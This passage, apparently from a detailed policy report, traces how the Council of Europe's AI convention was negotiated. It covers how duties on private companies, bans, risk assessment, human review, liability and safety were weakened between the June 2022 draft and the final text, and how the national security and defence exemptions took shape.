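Before that session, the secretariat circulated a version with several opt-out clauses. According to Ævarsdóttir, one of them would have let a state exclude companies only under strict conditions, and the state would still have had to take appropriate steps against the risks they posed. The closed drafting group then produced a different solution. Ævarsdóttir, who could attend the full sessions but not the drafting group, calls the result "à la carte" and writes that the group submitted it at the very last stage, with no time for meaningful analysis or debate.

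| Version | Private activities covered | What a state would have to do about them |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 draft | All | Apply the convention |
| January 2023 draft | Those in listed contexts, such as essential services | Apply the convention, in part only as far as existing law already bound companies |
| US proposal, June 2023 | None, unless the state includes them | Nothing, unless it opts in |
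| July 2023 draft | Not specified | Not specified |
| December 2023, Option A | All, by implication | Apply the convention |
| December 2023, Option B | All that could interfere with the protected values | Take "appropriate steps" to realise the convention |
| December 2023, Option C | The same | Take steps to "address progressively" the risks, in line with the convention's requirements |
| EU proposal, January 2024 | All, unless the state excludes them | Apply the convention, unless it opts out |
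| Final text, Article 3(1)(b) | All that could interfere with the protected values | "Address" the risks, by applying Chapters II to VI or by other measures |

### What the final clause requires

Article 3(1)(a) of the Council of Europe's final text says each party "shall apply this Convention" to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors acting on their behalf. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this includes companies that work under a contract with a public authority or provide public services. If a ministry hires a company to run a benefits system on a commercial AI model, the convention's full set of duties covers that company's work. Stoyanova notes that lawyers could dispute what it means to act on a public authority's behalf, so it is less certain that the duties also cover the developer that trained the model and sold it to many customers.

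Point (b) deals with everything else that companies do. Each party "shall address risks and impacts" arising from private actors' AI activities "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of this Convention". A state must "apply" the convention to itself, which means carrying out every article, but it only has to "address" the risks from companies, which means doing something suitable about them.

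The explanatory report interprets "address" as requiring a state to adopt or maintain legislative, administrative or other measures, so merely acknowledging the risks is not enough. But the report also says that a party does not necessarily need new legislation and may use voluntary measures. A government could therefore rely on existing laws, or support a code of conduct that companies are free to ignore, and argue that it has met a binding duty.

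Point (b) closely resembles Option C of the December 2023 draft, but the negotiators strengthened the obligation in one way and weakened it in another. They strengthened it by dropping "progressively" and replacing a promise to take steps with a plain "shall". They weakened it by changing the standard states must meet. Option C had required states to act "in accordance with the requirements of this Convention", while the final clause requires only conformity with the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 1, this means that AI activities should be fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government can justify many more policies under a general aim than under a list of requirements. The gradual approach also survives in the explanatory report, where the drafters expect the methods of states that do not apply the full convention to companies "to develop over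 time".

Each party must then submit a declaration of how it intends to carry out this duty. It can apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. These chapters contain nearly all of the convention's substance, including the principles, the remedies for people harmed by AI and the duty to manage risks. Alternatively, the party can take "other appropriate measures", which the treaty does not define. Hoxtell credits the Commission with securing the requirement to declare. The Secretary General passes each declaration on to the other parties, so a government that wants to leave companies largely alone must still disclose which option it has chosen.

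A party may change its declaration at any time, even to the weaker option, without giving a reason or notice or getting other parties' consent. A new government could thus stop applying the full chapters to companies by notifying the Council of Europe. By contrast, even a small amendment to the treaty needs the acceptance of every party. This difference helped make the compromise acceptable, since no government had to bind its successors on the point it found hardest. It also means that neither companies nor the people the convention is supposed to protect can count on a declaration lasting.

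The last sentence of point (b) limits this freedom. In carrying out the duty, a party may not suspend, depart from or limit the application of its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a government cannot use its declaration as an excuse for breaching them.

How much protection this gives depends on what the state has already promised. Members of the Council of Europe must protect people from certain abuses by private parties under the European Convention on Human Rights, and individuals can take them to the European Court of Human Rights if they don't. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel are not parties to that convention. The sentence preserves their duties under other human rights treaties, but individuals have no comparable court in which to enforce them.

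### Whether the opt-in side won

Hoxtell concludes that "the opt-in approach prevailed", because states can choose whether and how to apply the treaty's obligations to companies. When the treaty opened for signature, Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought its opt-in nature made it not especially binding, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. In its May 2024 announcement, the Council of Europe instead described the same clause as covering the private sector and giving governments two ways to comply.

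The example of a company that sells a discriminatory recruitment system shows where these accounts differ. In a state that has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI, the government must ensure that a rejected applicant can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. It must also require someone to assess such systems for risks. In a state that has chosen "other appropriate measures", the government might cite its existing law on discrimination at work and a voluntary code for AI developers. It would owe the applicant none of the convention's specific remedies, but would still have to show that it had dealt with the risk. Under the American proposal of June 2023, a state that had made no declaration would not have had to do anything about the company.

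Hoxtell is therefore right that the specific duties in Chapters II to VI reach companies only if a state agrees to apply them. The Council of Europe is also right that every party has some duty to address risks from private actors and cannot avoid it by staying silent. That general duty was a gain over the American proposal. The gain is small, though, because a state with courts, a consumer protection law and rules against discrimination could claim to have met the duty before joining, and only a government that did nothing would clearly be in breach.

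Stoyanova doubts that the two options differ much in practice. Both require measures, the explanatory report leaves their form open, and in either case the convention regulates companies only indirectly, through the duties of states. This argument is convincing about the form of the measures, because even a state that applies the full chapters may use guidance and other non-binding instruments for many of its duties. The options differ more in content, because Chapters II to VI give other governments a list of subjects to ask about, such as complaints, documentation and risk assessment, while "other appropriate measures" does not.

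Stoyanova also offers a more demanding interpretation. Because the treaty aims for consistency with human rights, lawyers should read the clause together with human rights law, which in Europe requires states to take preventive action against some private harms. On that reading, a purely voluntary code would not be enough where the risk was serious. The argument is strongest for Council of Europe members, because a court has already developed those duties for them, and would be weaker for the United States.

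The explanatory report does not settle what "address" means. One paragraph describes obligations meant to bring AI activities in "both the public and private sectors" into full compliance with the convention, but a later one allows voluntary measures for companies. The records that might show what the negotiators understood by the word remain closed.

Judged on obligation, precision and delegation, the duty to cover companies remained mandatory but lost most of its precision. The June 2022 version would have required each state to give companies the duties set out in the convention, while the final text lets each state choose its own measures. This diluted the duty, although governments had never agreed to the first version. At least some of them still supported full coverage in December 2023, when it remained as Option A.

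### The Parliamentary Assembly's objections

Before ministers adopt a Council of Europe treaty, they must hear the opinion of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which is made up of members of national parliaments. In April 2024, PACE welcomed the convention but regretted that it did not cover companies as fully as public authorities.

That opinion was based on a report by Ævarsdóttir. The report's draft opinion called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole", because private firms develop and deploy many AI systems. It also argued that the choice between two options made the treaty's obligations hard to predict, and that states already had a duty to protect people from abuses by companies. In 2020 the Assembly had concluded that companies' voluntary ethical codes were not enough to regulate AI, but the treaty's explanatory report now allowed governments to rely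 on voluntary measures.

The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions made the same complaint, saying that a different regime for companies, which might include non-binding regulation, created "an important protection gap". Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director, said he had pushed hard for a strong instrument on the private sector. He agreed with those who were unhappy with how the negotiations had developed. His criticism carries some weight because he had hoped in 2022 for a treaty with global reach, and officials had used the aim of wide membership to justify flexibility.

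Ævarsdóttir, who had followed the talks closely, preferred Option A. She would also have accepted the conditional opt-out circulated before the last session, since it would have let a minority of states exclude companies while the convention covered them everywhere else. She ranked the final compromise third, below the opt-out, even though the opt-out would also have let the United States exclude its companies.

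Ævarsdóttir nevertheless proposed no amendment on this point, though her report proposed several to other articles. She thought it unrealistic to reopen the talks because governments had found the compromise so difficult to reach. The draft opinion instead urged every member state to apply Chapters II to VI to companies when it ratified. She also saw some compensation in another part of the compromise, which requires each state to report to the Conference of the Parties on what it does about private actors. She hoped that pressure from other governments would gradually lead the reluctant ones to do more.

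### The declarations on record

Few governments have said yet which they chose. In October 2026, the Dutch government's copy of the Council of Europe's treaty record listed 21 signatories, counting the EU as one, and only three had made a declaration about private actors.

When Norway signed on 5 September 2024, it made a one-sentence declaration that it would apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. It listed no exceptions and did not limit the promise to particular laws or sectors. This is the choice the Parliamentary Assembly had asked for, and it comes closest to the June 2022 draft.

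Ukraine chose the other option when it signed on 15 May 2025, declaring that it would "take other appropriate measures" with respect to private entities, in a manner consistent with the convention's object and purpose. The declaration repeats the wording of Article 3 and names no law, authority or programme. A party must specify "how" it intends to act, and Ukraine has complied if naming one of the two options is enough. But according to the explanatory report, the aim is transparency, and the declaration gives other governments almost no information. Ukraine has not ratified the treaty and can still replace the declaration with a fuller one.

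Ukraine's choice also shows that the flexible option appealed to governments beyond those that had pushed for it, since none of the accounts of the dispute lists Ukraine among the supporters of the American position.

The European Union submitted its declaration when it ratified on 15 May 2026. The EU will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU, "through the implementation of" the AI Act. Under the declaration, other EU laws may also contribute. Formally the EU chose the same option as Norway, but it specified the means in advance. EU officials had planned for this throughout the talks. According to Hoxtell, they knew that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the convention.

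The declaration therefore adds nothing to what EU law already required of frontier AI developers in Europe. If EU legislators relax the AI Act, the way the EU implements the convention will change too, without a new declaration. Other parties could then object that the weakened law no longer gave effect to Chapters II to VI, since the EU has promised to apply those chapters and not just to keep its own law. The declaration also mentions only companies that sell, supply or use systems in the EU, whereas the convention covers the design and development of AI. It therefore might not cover a firm that develops a system in the EU solely for customers elsewhere.

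The United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and Israel all signed without declaring a choice, since Article 3 lets a state wait until it ratifies. The governments that fought hardest for the freedom to decide have therefore not had to decide, and nobody can yet say what they would do about the companies on their territory. If the United States did ratify and chose "other appropriate measures", it could cite Ukraine's declaration as a precedent for not naming any.

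## How specific duties became general principles

A government that applies Chapters II to VI to companies, as Norway and the EU have promised to do, takes on less than the June 2022 draft would have required. While delegations argued about whether the convention's duties should cover companies, the drafters loosened the duties themselves, mainly in the autumn of 2022, the first half of 2023, and the three months before the talks ended in March 2024.

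The table compares the Council of Europe's June 2022 draft and later drafts with the final text. The last column describes only what the convention permits, which other treaties or national laws may still forbid.

| Duty in an earlier draft | When it weakened or vanished | Final text | What a state may now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban social scoring and public authorities' use of biometric AI (June 2022, Article 14) | Gone by January 2023 | "Assess the need for" a ban on uses the state itself considers incompatible with the treaty's values (Article 16) | Use facial recognition on crowds after deciding that no ban is needed |
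| Use a risk-assessment method based on a binding appendix (June 2022, Article 11) | Gone by January 2023 | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks (Article 16) | Choose any method |
| Make AI providers and users reduce risks (June 2022, Article 12; January 2023, Article 25) | Weaker in January 2023; no named actors from July 2023 | Have measures that "seek to ensure" that harms are "adequately addressed" (Article 16) | Assess risks itself and place no such duty on developers |
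| Give people a right to human review (June 2022, Article 7; January 2023, Article 20) | Gone in July 2023 | "Effective procedural guarantees" under existing law (Article 15) | Offer only an automated appeal |
| Ensure legal liability for unlawful harm (June 2022, Article 5; January 2023, Article 14) | Gone in July 2023 | "Accountability and responsibility" (Article 9) | Rely on administrative procedures, with no right to damages |
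| Set auditability requirements (June 2022, Article 5; January 2023, Article 15) | Gone in July 2023 | "Adequate transparency and oversight requirements" (Article 8) | Require public information but no records that an auditor could check |
| Set safety and robustness requirements (June 2022, Article 5; July 2023, Article 11) | In brackets in December 2023; gone in March 2024 | "Promote the reliability" of AI, "as appropriate" (Article 12) | Publish advice and set no requirements |
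| Protect whistleblowers (December 2023, Article 19, in brackets) | Gone in March 2024 | No article | Let companies dismiss staff who report dangers |
| Preserve health and the environment (January and December 2023, Article 11) | Gone in July 2023, restored in December, gone again in March 2024 | Preamble only | Leave both out of its AI rules |

### The bans

Article 14 of the June 2022 draft would have banned public authorities from using AI to identify people, sort them into categories or infer their emotions from biometric data, such as images of their faces. It would also have banned social scoring, in which an AI system rates people to decide their access to essential services, if the scores led to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life or to treatment out of proportion to what a person had done. The ban on social scoring was not limited to public authorities. A general clause would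 have banned any other government use that was incompatible with democratic values, had no legitimate aim and was unnecessary.

The biometric ban had no exceptions apart from the treaty's exclusion of national defence, so it would have covered automated passport gates as well as cameras that identify protesters.

A separate article required every state to have the legal power to suspend or ban other systems that posed an unacceptable risk, if nothing else could reduce that risk. Schneider's revision, the Council of Europe's January 2023 draft, deleted the list of banned practices but kept a weaker form of this power. In July 2023 this became a duty to put "mechanisms" for a ban in place. By March 2024 a state only had to assess whether it needed a ban.

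The final text requires a government to consider a ban only when it judges a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and even then it may choose "other appropriate measures" instead. A police force that scanned a demonstration with facial recognition would have breached the June 2022 ban by doing so. Under the final text, the government has no duty to consider banning the practice if it decides that the practice is compatible with all three. Article 4 still requires the practice to be consistent with the state's human rights obligations, but critics would have to argue from the facts of the case that it wasn't.

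The bans disappeared between the September 2022 session, whose agenda listed a "first reading" of the June draft, and the revised draft of 6 January 2023. The revised draft came before the full reading of 2023, five months before the American opt-in proposal and a year before the deadlock over companies, so those later disputes cannot explain the loss of the bans.

Written comments from September 2022, compiled by the Council of Europe, may help explain why the draft's specific duties became general principles. Japan listed all three parts of Article 14 among provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and hard to carry out. Malta agreed that states should regulate social scoring, but objected that the draft banned the use of AI in an activity instead of the activity itself. On that argument, a government barred from ranking its citizens with an algorithm should also be barred from ranking them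 by hand. Sweden asked why the draft had singled out these practices, since the explanatory report called them only "a few examples" of systems that might need attention.

Others wanted to keep the bans or add detail. Türkiye asked for a more detailed text that drew on the preparatory committee's work, especially on risk levels and bans. The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance welcomed the ban on social scoring. Microsoft argued for strict safeguards, including tests for errors across demographic groups, on police use of facial recognition, which the draft would have prohibited altogether.

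The compilation lists no submission from the United States or Canada, although their delegations could have objected in the meeting. Japan and Malta opposed the bans in writing, but the comments do not show whose objections persuaded Schneider to drop them.

### The blank appendix and HUDERIA

The June 2022 draft also required each state to adopt a method for assessing the risks of AI, based on a model in an appendix. The appendix page contained only the words "Under development". If the negotiators had completed the appendix, the model would have bound every party. The parties could have revised the model by unanimous agreement, and changes would have taken effect 30 days after notification.

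The secretariat was already writing the method, which it called HUDERIA, short for a human rights, democracy and rule of law risk and impact assessment. Statewatch published a confidential draft of it from the Council of Europe. A city that wanted to use AI to rank applicants for social housing would have followed these steps:

1. Analyse the context. The city would check whether the system informed decisions that affect people's rights in one of the sectors on a list. It would then look for risk factors, such as past discrimination in the housing data or a technique that nobody had validated for a similar purpose.
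2. Consult the people affected, such as applicants and tenants, with more consultation where the risk was higher.
3. Answer a set of questions about possible harms and judge how severe they would be.
4. Plan how to reduce those harms and, where appropriate, give people a way to seek a remedy.
5. Repeat the assessment at regular intervals until the city retired the system.

The draft left each state to decide the "exact modalities" of both the risk analysis and the consultation, on the assumption that national authorities were better placed to make such choices. A binding appendix would have made states follow the same broad steps, but two states could still have rated the same housing system differently.

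The steering bureau discussed the method on 4 November 2022. Later that month Schneider set out a new plan in the Council of Europe's *Proposal regarding the examination of issues relating to risk and impact assessment* (2022). The convention would contain a general duty to assess risks, with certain defined elements. A separate, non-binding document would explain the method, and a non-binding model would help people apply it.

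Schneider's paper justified separating the method from the convention by citing the complexity and importance of the two texts. It set deadlines of November 2023 for the convention and the end of 2024 for the method, so keeping them together would probably have delayed the treaty. Flexibility was a weaker reason, since the secretariat had chosen an appendix because it would be easy to revise.

Governments had also objected. In September 2022 Japan listed the duty to adopt a method among the provisions it found too ambitious, and Sweden asked whether anyone had assessed the administrative burden. Slovakia warned about the effect on private companies in January 2023, after Schneider had proposed the split, so its warning may have helped the plan win approval but did not prompt it.

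The committee adopted the HUDERIA methodology on 28 November 2024, six months after the convention. According to FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, the committee added the model, a set of practical assessment questions, in November 2025. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA page describes the model as a way to collect information about a system's context, design and deployment. The Council of Europe published an edition of HUDERIA in April 2026.

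In 2022, Schneider's paper presented the Council of Europe's methodology, HUDERIA, as a way to help states meet the treaty's requirements and to guarantee "a uniform approach across countries". However, HUDERIA is, by its own terms, guidance without legal effect. It offers states far more than the blank appendix did, but they do not have to use it and may use other frameworks instead. The committee also specified that it is not "an interpretive aid" for the convention, so if one party's risk assessments ignored discrimination, another party could not rely on HUDERIA to show that the treaty required more.

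### What the July 2023 draft removed

The duty to make companies reduce risks weakened in stages. The June 2022 draft required states to make providers and users apply "all necessary" measures to any system that posed a significant risk. In January 2023 this became "sufficient" measures. Sweden is the likely source of the change, because its written comments had questioned "all necessary" and suggested "sufficient", though Microsoft had also asked for a more moderate standard. "All necessary" might have required a developer to run any further test it knew would reduce a risk, while "sufficient" would have let it stop once the risk was low enough.

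The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) kept the word "sufficient" but no longer specified who had to take the measures. The final text requires states only to have measures that "seek to ensure" that harmful effects are adequately addressed. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a state may carry out risk assessment "at regulatory level", by sorting AI systems into risk categories. A government could therefore classify systems itself and never require a developer to assess one. The first two drafts would not have allowed this, because they required states to make providers and users take precautions and keep records.

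The explanatory report describes Article 16 as requiring "sufficient preventive and mitigating measures", although the article no longer contains those words. A government that wanted a stricter interpretation could cite this passage, but the report is not an authoritative guide to the treaty.

The July 2023 draft dropped the right to human review. Until then, the draft would have given people the right to have a human review any decision affecting their human rights that an AI system had made or substantially informed. National law would have governed how they used this right, and states could have restricted it for reasons such as public safety. The July draft replaced this right with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" in accordance with existing law.

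The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft recognised "the importance of human review" in an introductory phrase, but the final text dropped even that. The explanatory report gives human review as an example of what effective guarantees should include. A welfare agency that refused a claim by algorithm and sent appeals to a second algorithm would have breached the first two drafts. The final text would forbid this only if the state's existing obligations required a human to be involved, or if other governments accepted that an automated appeal could never be effective.

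The same draft dropped legal liability. The June 2022 version had required "a continuous chain of accountability, responsibility and legal liability" throughout a system's life. This would have helped where a hospital blamed the company that sold it a diagnostic system, the company blamed the developer of the underlying model, and the patient could sue none of them. The January 2023 draft had kept liability but removed the reference to a chain.

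The final text requires "accountability and responsibility", which the explanatory report says may include civil or criminal liability. A state could instead set up an administrative procedure that names the organisation at fault but awards no damages to the person harmed. However, the earlier drafts covered only "unlawful" harm, so they would have added little in countries whose law did not already treat the harm as wrongful. The final article also covers all adverse effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, while the July draft covered only violations of human rights.

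Auditability means that someone other than the developer can examine how a system works and whether it follows the rules. The first two drafts required states to set auditability requirements suited to the risks, but the July draft kept only the requirements for transparency and oversight. A state can now require a company to publish a description of its system without requiring it to keep the records an auditor would need to check that description. Dropping auditability was a smaller loss than the others, because no draft had specified who would carry out audits or how often. The explanatory report still mentions audit programmes as one possible form of oversight.

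These deletions are weak evidence of what governments had agreed. The July draft uses asterisks to mark wording that Schneider had proposed with the secretariat's help and the committee had not yet discussed. The articles on accountability, transparency, procedural safeguards and risk management are all marked this way. Schneider wrote them after hearing delegations go through the whole text, so the changes may reflect objections at those meetings. Japan had complained in 2022 about the liability and human review clauses, but not about the auditability clause, which was also deleted. No later draft restored any of these duties, so any government that wanted them back did not persuade the others.

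### What the final session removed

The duty to set safety requirements lasted longest. From June 2022 to July 2023, every draft required states to ensure that AI systems met adequate requirements on safety, security, data quality and robustness. The July 2023 draft added performance to the list. Japan had called this duty too ambitious in 2022, but it stayed in the drafts for more than a year afterwards.

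By December 2023 the article was in square brackets, which marked wording that delegations had not agreed on. The bracketed wording included a proposal to "promote" reliability and safety through measures that "could include" requirements. The text that the Council of Europe circulated on 15 March 2024, the day after the last session, adopted this approach. The article now required states to promote reliability and trust, "as appropriate", and let them choose whether to do so through requirements on quality and security.

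The English article no longer mentions safety or robustness. The French version uses *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security, but it also makes the requirements optional. According to the explanatory report, measures should aim to make systems "secure and safe by design". A state that published a brochure on choosing reliable software could argue that it had promoted reliability. The July 2023 draft would have required that state to have safety requirements in place.

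The change came while delegations were deadlocked over how to treat companies, but no public record shows who asked for it or whether it was part of the bargain on that issue. Governments that did not want to regulate companies had an obvious reason to weaken a safety duty, but once they could choose "other appropriate measures" for companies, a strict safety article would have bound them only for AI used by or for public authorities. The weaker article also requires less of states that apply the full chapters to companies.

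Whistleblower protection was a late addition that never gained full agreement. It first appeared in December 2023, as a bracketed article requiring states to take "appropriate measures" to protect people who report AI activities that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and was gone by March 2024. The explanatory report mentions protection from retaliation as "one option, in some cases". An engineer fired for reporting that a model failed its safety tests would therefore have to rely on national employment law.

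Negotiators repeatedly added and removed provisions on health and the environment. The June 2022 draft required states to minimise harm to both from the misuse of AI. The January 2023 draft had a separate article on them, which the July draft dropped, keeping only a reference to the environment in the article on risk management. The December draft restored the separate article, with the environment in brackets, but negotiators removed the article at the final session. The preamble now encourages consideration of wider risks, including those to health and the environment, but a preamble creates no duty of its own. A state could therefore approve a large expansion of AI without considering its energy use and still comply with the convention.

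The March 2024 deletions differ from the loss of the bans because governments had by then worked on the text for more than a year. But the December draft was still subject to reservations, and states had not accepted the whistleblower article, the reference to the environment or the exact wording on safety, all of which were in brackets. The duty to preserve health was not in brackets, so its removal is the clearest case of governments dropping something they had provisionally accepted.

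### Article 16 and what the negotiators added

The treaty's duty to manage risks, by contrast, was weakened and then restored. By January 2023 it had shrunk to giving companies and other users of AI "effective guidance" on how to assess and reduce risks. The July draft turned this back into a duty to take measures and listed what those measures had to contain. Much of that list survives in Article 16, so the final text gives states more detail on risk assessment than the June 2022 draft, whose appendix was empty.

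Under Article 16, a state's measures must take account of how people will use a system and how severe and likely its effects could be. They must apply repeatedly throughout the system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must consider the views of people whose rights the system might affect, and require testing before first use and after significant changes.

The July version was stricter in several respects. Under it, states had to consider how long harm would last and whether it could be reversed, and where appropriate they had to require publication of what had been done about the risks. The March 2024 version contained neither provision, but it included a new duty to test a system again after significant changes.

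The wording became firmer after the negotiations closed. In the version of 15 March 2024, a state's measures "should" contain the listed elements. The treaty that ministers adopted in May omits "should", so the elements are mandatory, except those that apply only "where appropriate".

At least one large developer wanted the testing duty to be more specific. In its 2022 comments, Microsoft complained that the June draft hardly mentioned testing and urged the committee to endorse continuous testing by both developers and the organisations that use their systems. The July 2023 draft added testing before first use "if appropriate", though no document shows that Microsoft's comment led to the change.

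People's right to know that they are dealing with a machine survived in a weaker form. In the first two drafts, states had to ensure this right and, where appropriate, offer people the option of dealing with a human. By December 2023, the option of a human had been removed, and "seek to" had been added in brackets before "ensure". The final text keeps "seek to ensure" and adds "as appropriate for the context". According to the explanatory report, a chatbot on a government website would probably need a notice, while police could omit it if it would defeat the purpose of an investigation.

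The June 2022 draft had also required that people be told when AI was used to make a decision about them. The final text only requires information about a system to reach the people affected "where appropriate and applicable". In April 2024 the Parliamentary Assembly argued that the treaty could have been clearer about a government's duty to tell citizens when it uses AI to make binding administrative decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

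None of the first three drafts required the labelling of AI-generated content. The December 2023 draft proposed, in brackets, that states enable people to detect such content, and the final text includes "the identification of content generated by artificial intelligence systems" in the article on transparency. The explanatory report suggests labels and watermarks (signals embedded in a system's output), but only if they are available and have proved effective. A state must therefore address the identification of such content but need not make any particular label compulsory.

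Negotiators also strengthened the article on remedies. Earlier drafts had promised effective redress in general terms. In December 2023, a bracketed clause gave people the possibility of complaining to an oversight body or other public authority, and the final text requires an effective way to complain to "competent authorities". The talks therefore strengthened some duties, but the additions mostly concern information and procedure, and none forbids a use of AI.

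### How the wording gave states more discretion

Many of the losses came from small changes of wording that recur throughout the treaty. The article on democratic institutions shows several of them:

| Version | What a state had to do |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Take "all necessary measures to preserve" the integrity of democratic institutions |
| July 2023 | Take "the necessary measures to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine them |
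| December 2023 and final text | "Adopt or maintain measures that seek to ensure" the same |

Suppose AI-generated fake videos disrupt a state's election. Under the January wording, other governments could have asked whether the state had done everything necessary to protect the vote. Under the final wording, the state could point to an existing election law meant to prevent such interference, even if it had failed.

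The phrase "adopt or maintain" appears nowhere in the July 2023 draft, but by December it introduced most of the general obligations and principles. It has a reasonable purpose, since a country with a strong data protection law should not have to pass a second one. But it also lets a government join the convention, declare its current laws sufficient and change nothing. According to the explanatory report, each state is expected to check first whether its existing rules can deal with the risks of AI, but each state does its own check.

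"Seek to ensure" weakens a duty further, because a state can comply by having measures that aim at the required result. The December draft included the phrase in brackets in the articles on accountability and privacy, but the final text omits it from both. It remains in the articles on democracy, notifying people that they are interacting with AI, harmful effects and public consultation.

States also gained a choice over the form of the measures. The first two drafts required each state to give effect to the treaty "in its domestic legislation", while the final text accepts "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". A state can therefore use a ministry circular where the drafts would have required a law. The word "appropriate" gives states similar discretion in many articles, since the state usually decides what is appropriate.

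References to national law multiplied in January 2023, when Schneider added "in accordance with its domestic law" to most of the principles. The final text replaces many of these with one general article, under which states apply the principles "in a manner appropriate" to their legal systems. According to the explanatory report, references to domestic law matter only where it protects human rights better than international law does, so a state cannot use a weak national law to escape an existing international duty. This does not help where international law has no clear rule, as may be the case with audits of AI models.

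Much of the detail cut from the articles reappears in the explanatory report, which mentions liability, audits, human review, safety by design and whistleblower protection. Like the June 2022 draft, the report calls for review procedures that would allow a state to reverse a ban. A government that followed all of these suggestions would come fairly close to the first draft on those subjects, but governments could ignore most of them without breaching the convention.

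## What was left out: security, defence and research before release

Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's final text, states need not apply the remaining duties to activities that protect national security. The article also excludes national defence altogether and exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The research exemption matters most to frontier AI developers, who may train, test and use a model for months before they release it.

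### National security

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exemption comes "with the understanding that" these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions. It is optional, so a government could still apply the convention to its intelligence agencies.

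The Council of Europe's explanatory report limits the national security exemption. The exemption covers companies as well as public bodies, but only for work related to national security. If a developer sells one model to an intelligence agency and to banks, a state may exempt the agency's use but not the banks'. The convention also covers ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake.

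Neither the article nor the report specifies who decides whether an activity relates to national security, so in practice the government claiming the exemption will usually decide. Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can hack into power stations. A government could classify the tests as a security matter and exclude them from the treaty. Other parties could reply that the model is a commercial product, and that the explanatory report keeps "dual use" systems within the treaty to the extent that their intended uses are unrelated to national security.

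The June 2022 draft excluded national defence but not intelligence work, so its ban on biometric identification would have applied to intelligence agencies. The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft contains the four versions of a national security exemption that delegations were then considering.

| Version | What a state could leave out | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, Option A | AI that protects "essential" national security interests, including intelligence work | Only "if" the activity complies with international law and respects democratic institutions |
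| December 2023, Option A2 | The same, with the reference to intelligence work in brackets | Only "if" the activity complies with international law |
| December 2023, Option B | Any measure the state "determines" is necessary for national security | The measure must be consistent with the state's international obligations |
| December 2023, Option C | Provisions that would restrict activities "necessary" to protect essential interests | Only "if" the activity complies with international law |
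| Final text | Activities "related to the protection of" national security interests | "With the understanding that" the activity complies with international law and respects democratic institutions |

The final text is closest to Option A, but the negotiators dropped "essential" and replaced "if" with "with the understanding that". Suppose an intelligence agency uses AI to spy illegally on journalists. Under Option A, the illegality would have ended the exemption, and the convention would have applied to the spying. Under the final wording, the government could argue that the exemption still holds and that it has broken only its other human rights obligations. The negotiators rejected Option B, which would have let each state decide what its security required.

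### The American case for covering national security

The United States pressed for a narrower treaty than the European Commission did in the dispute over companies, but for a wider one on national security. Hoxtell found that US officials wanted the convention to cover national security uses of AI, while the Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree to this.

According to Hoxtell's interviewees, US officials thought the treaty might set a global norm, and they believed states that respect human rights should not use national security to exempt themselves from it. The officials also wanted to keep out governments such as China's, which would have had to accept duties on their security services to join.

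The argument about China was weak, because every party will be able to veto a newcomer anyway. The argument about norms was stronger, because the United States wanted a treaty mainly about how governments use AI, and an exemption for national security excludes some of the uses that people are least able to discover or challenge.

The EU's position came from its own legislation. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not expressly exclude national security. Member states objected, citing the EU treaty provision that leaves national security to them, and the final Act excludes both military uses and national security. During that debate, the Commission was unsure how far its mandate in Strasbourg extended. Once EU governments had agreed on the exclusion, the Commission could not accept a duty in the convention that they had refused in the Act. The United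 States eventually gave way.

Hoxtell's account of the American motives rests on two anonymous interviews, one of them with a government negotiator, and no public document sets out the US proposal. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict a duty US officials would have accepted for their own agencies. The December draft's references to foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence suggest that at least one delegation, which the draft does not name, wanted explicit protection for spying.

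Even so, the account makes it harder to argue that the United States weakened a treaty Europe was trying to keep strong. The two main negotiators each turned down a duty they had no authority at home to accept. The United States did so on companies, and the Commission did so on national security.

### What civil society feared

Campaigners opposed the exemption before governments had agreed on its wording. In July 2023, the joint statement *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*, published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), called for no blanket exemptions for national security or defence. AlgorithmWatch later warned that states could use the exemption as cover for abuses.

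Campaigners also worried about how the exemption would combine with the weak duty on companies. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, calls this a possible "double blow" and quotes an open letter warning that the treaty would offer "little meaningful protection" to individuals. For example, a state could exempt a surveillance software company's sales to an intelligence agency on security grounds and deal with its sales to private clients through a voluntary code.

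Hoxtell credits civil society with securing the reference to international law and democratic institutions. This was a modest success, because all four versions in the December draft already mentioned international law, and states must obey their human rights treaties whether or not the convention refers to them.

### National defence

Article 3(4) reads in full: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It gives states no choice and sets no conditions. According to the explanatory report, the drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's work. The report adds that other international law still applies to military AI.

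The first draft already excluded defence, so the exclusion itself did not dilute the convention. The January 2023 draft also excluded it, according to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*, a commentary by an academic group that obtained the text. But the wording became broader, from AI systems used for defence purposes in the January and December 2023 versions to "matters relating to" defence in the final text. A defence ministry that uses AI to hire civilian accountants therefore has a better claim to exemption under the final text.

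The explanatory report discusses dual-use systems in relation to national security but not defence. If a developer adapts a general-purpose model for an army, the army's use is clearly outside the convention. The model's civilian uses should still be covered, but neither the convention nor the report explains how to treat development work that serves both.

### Research before release

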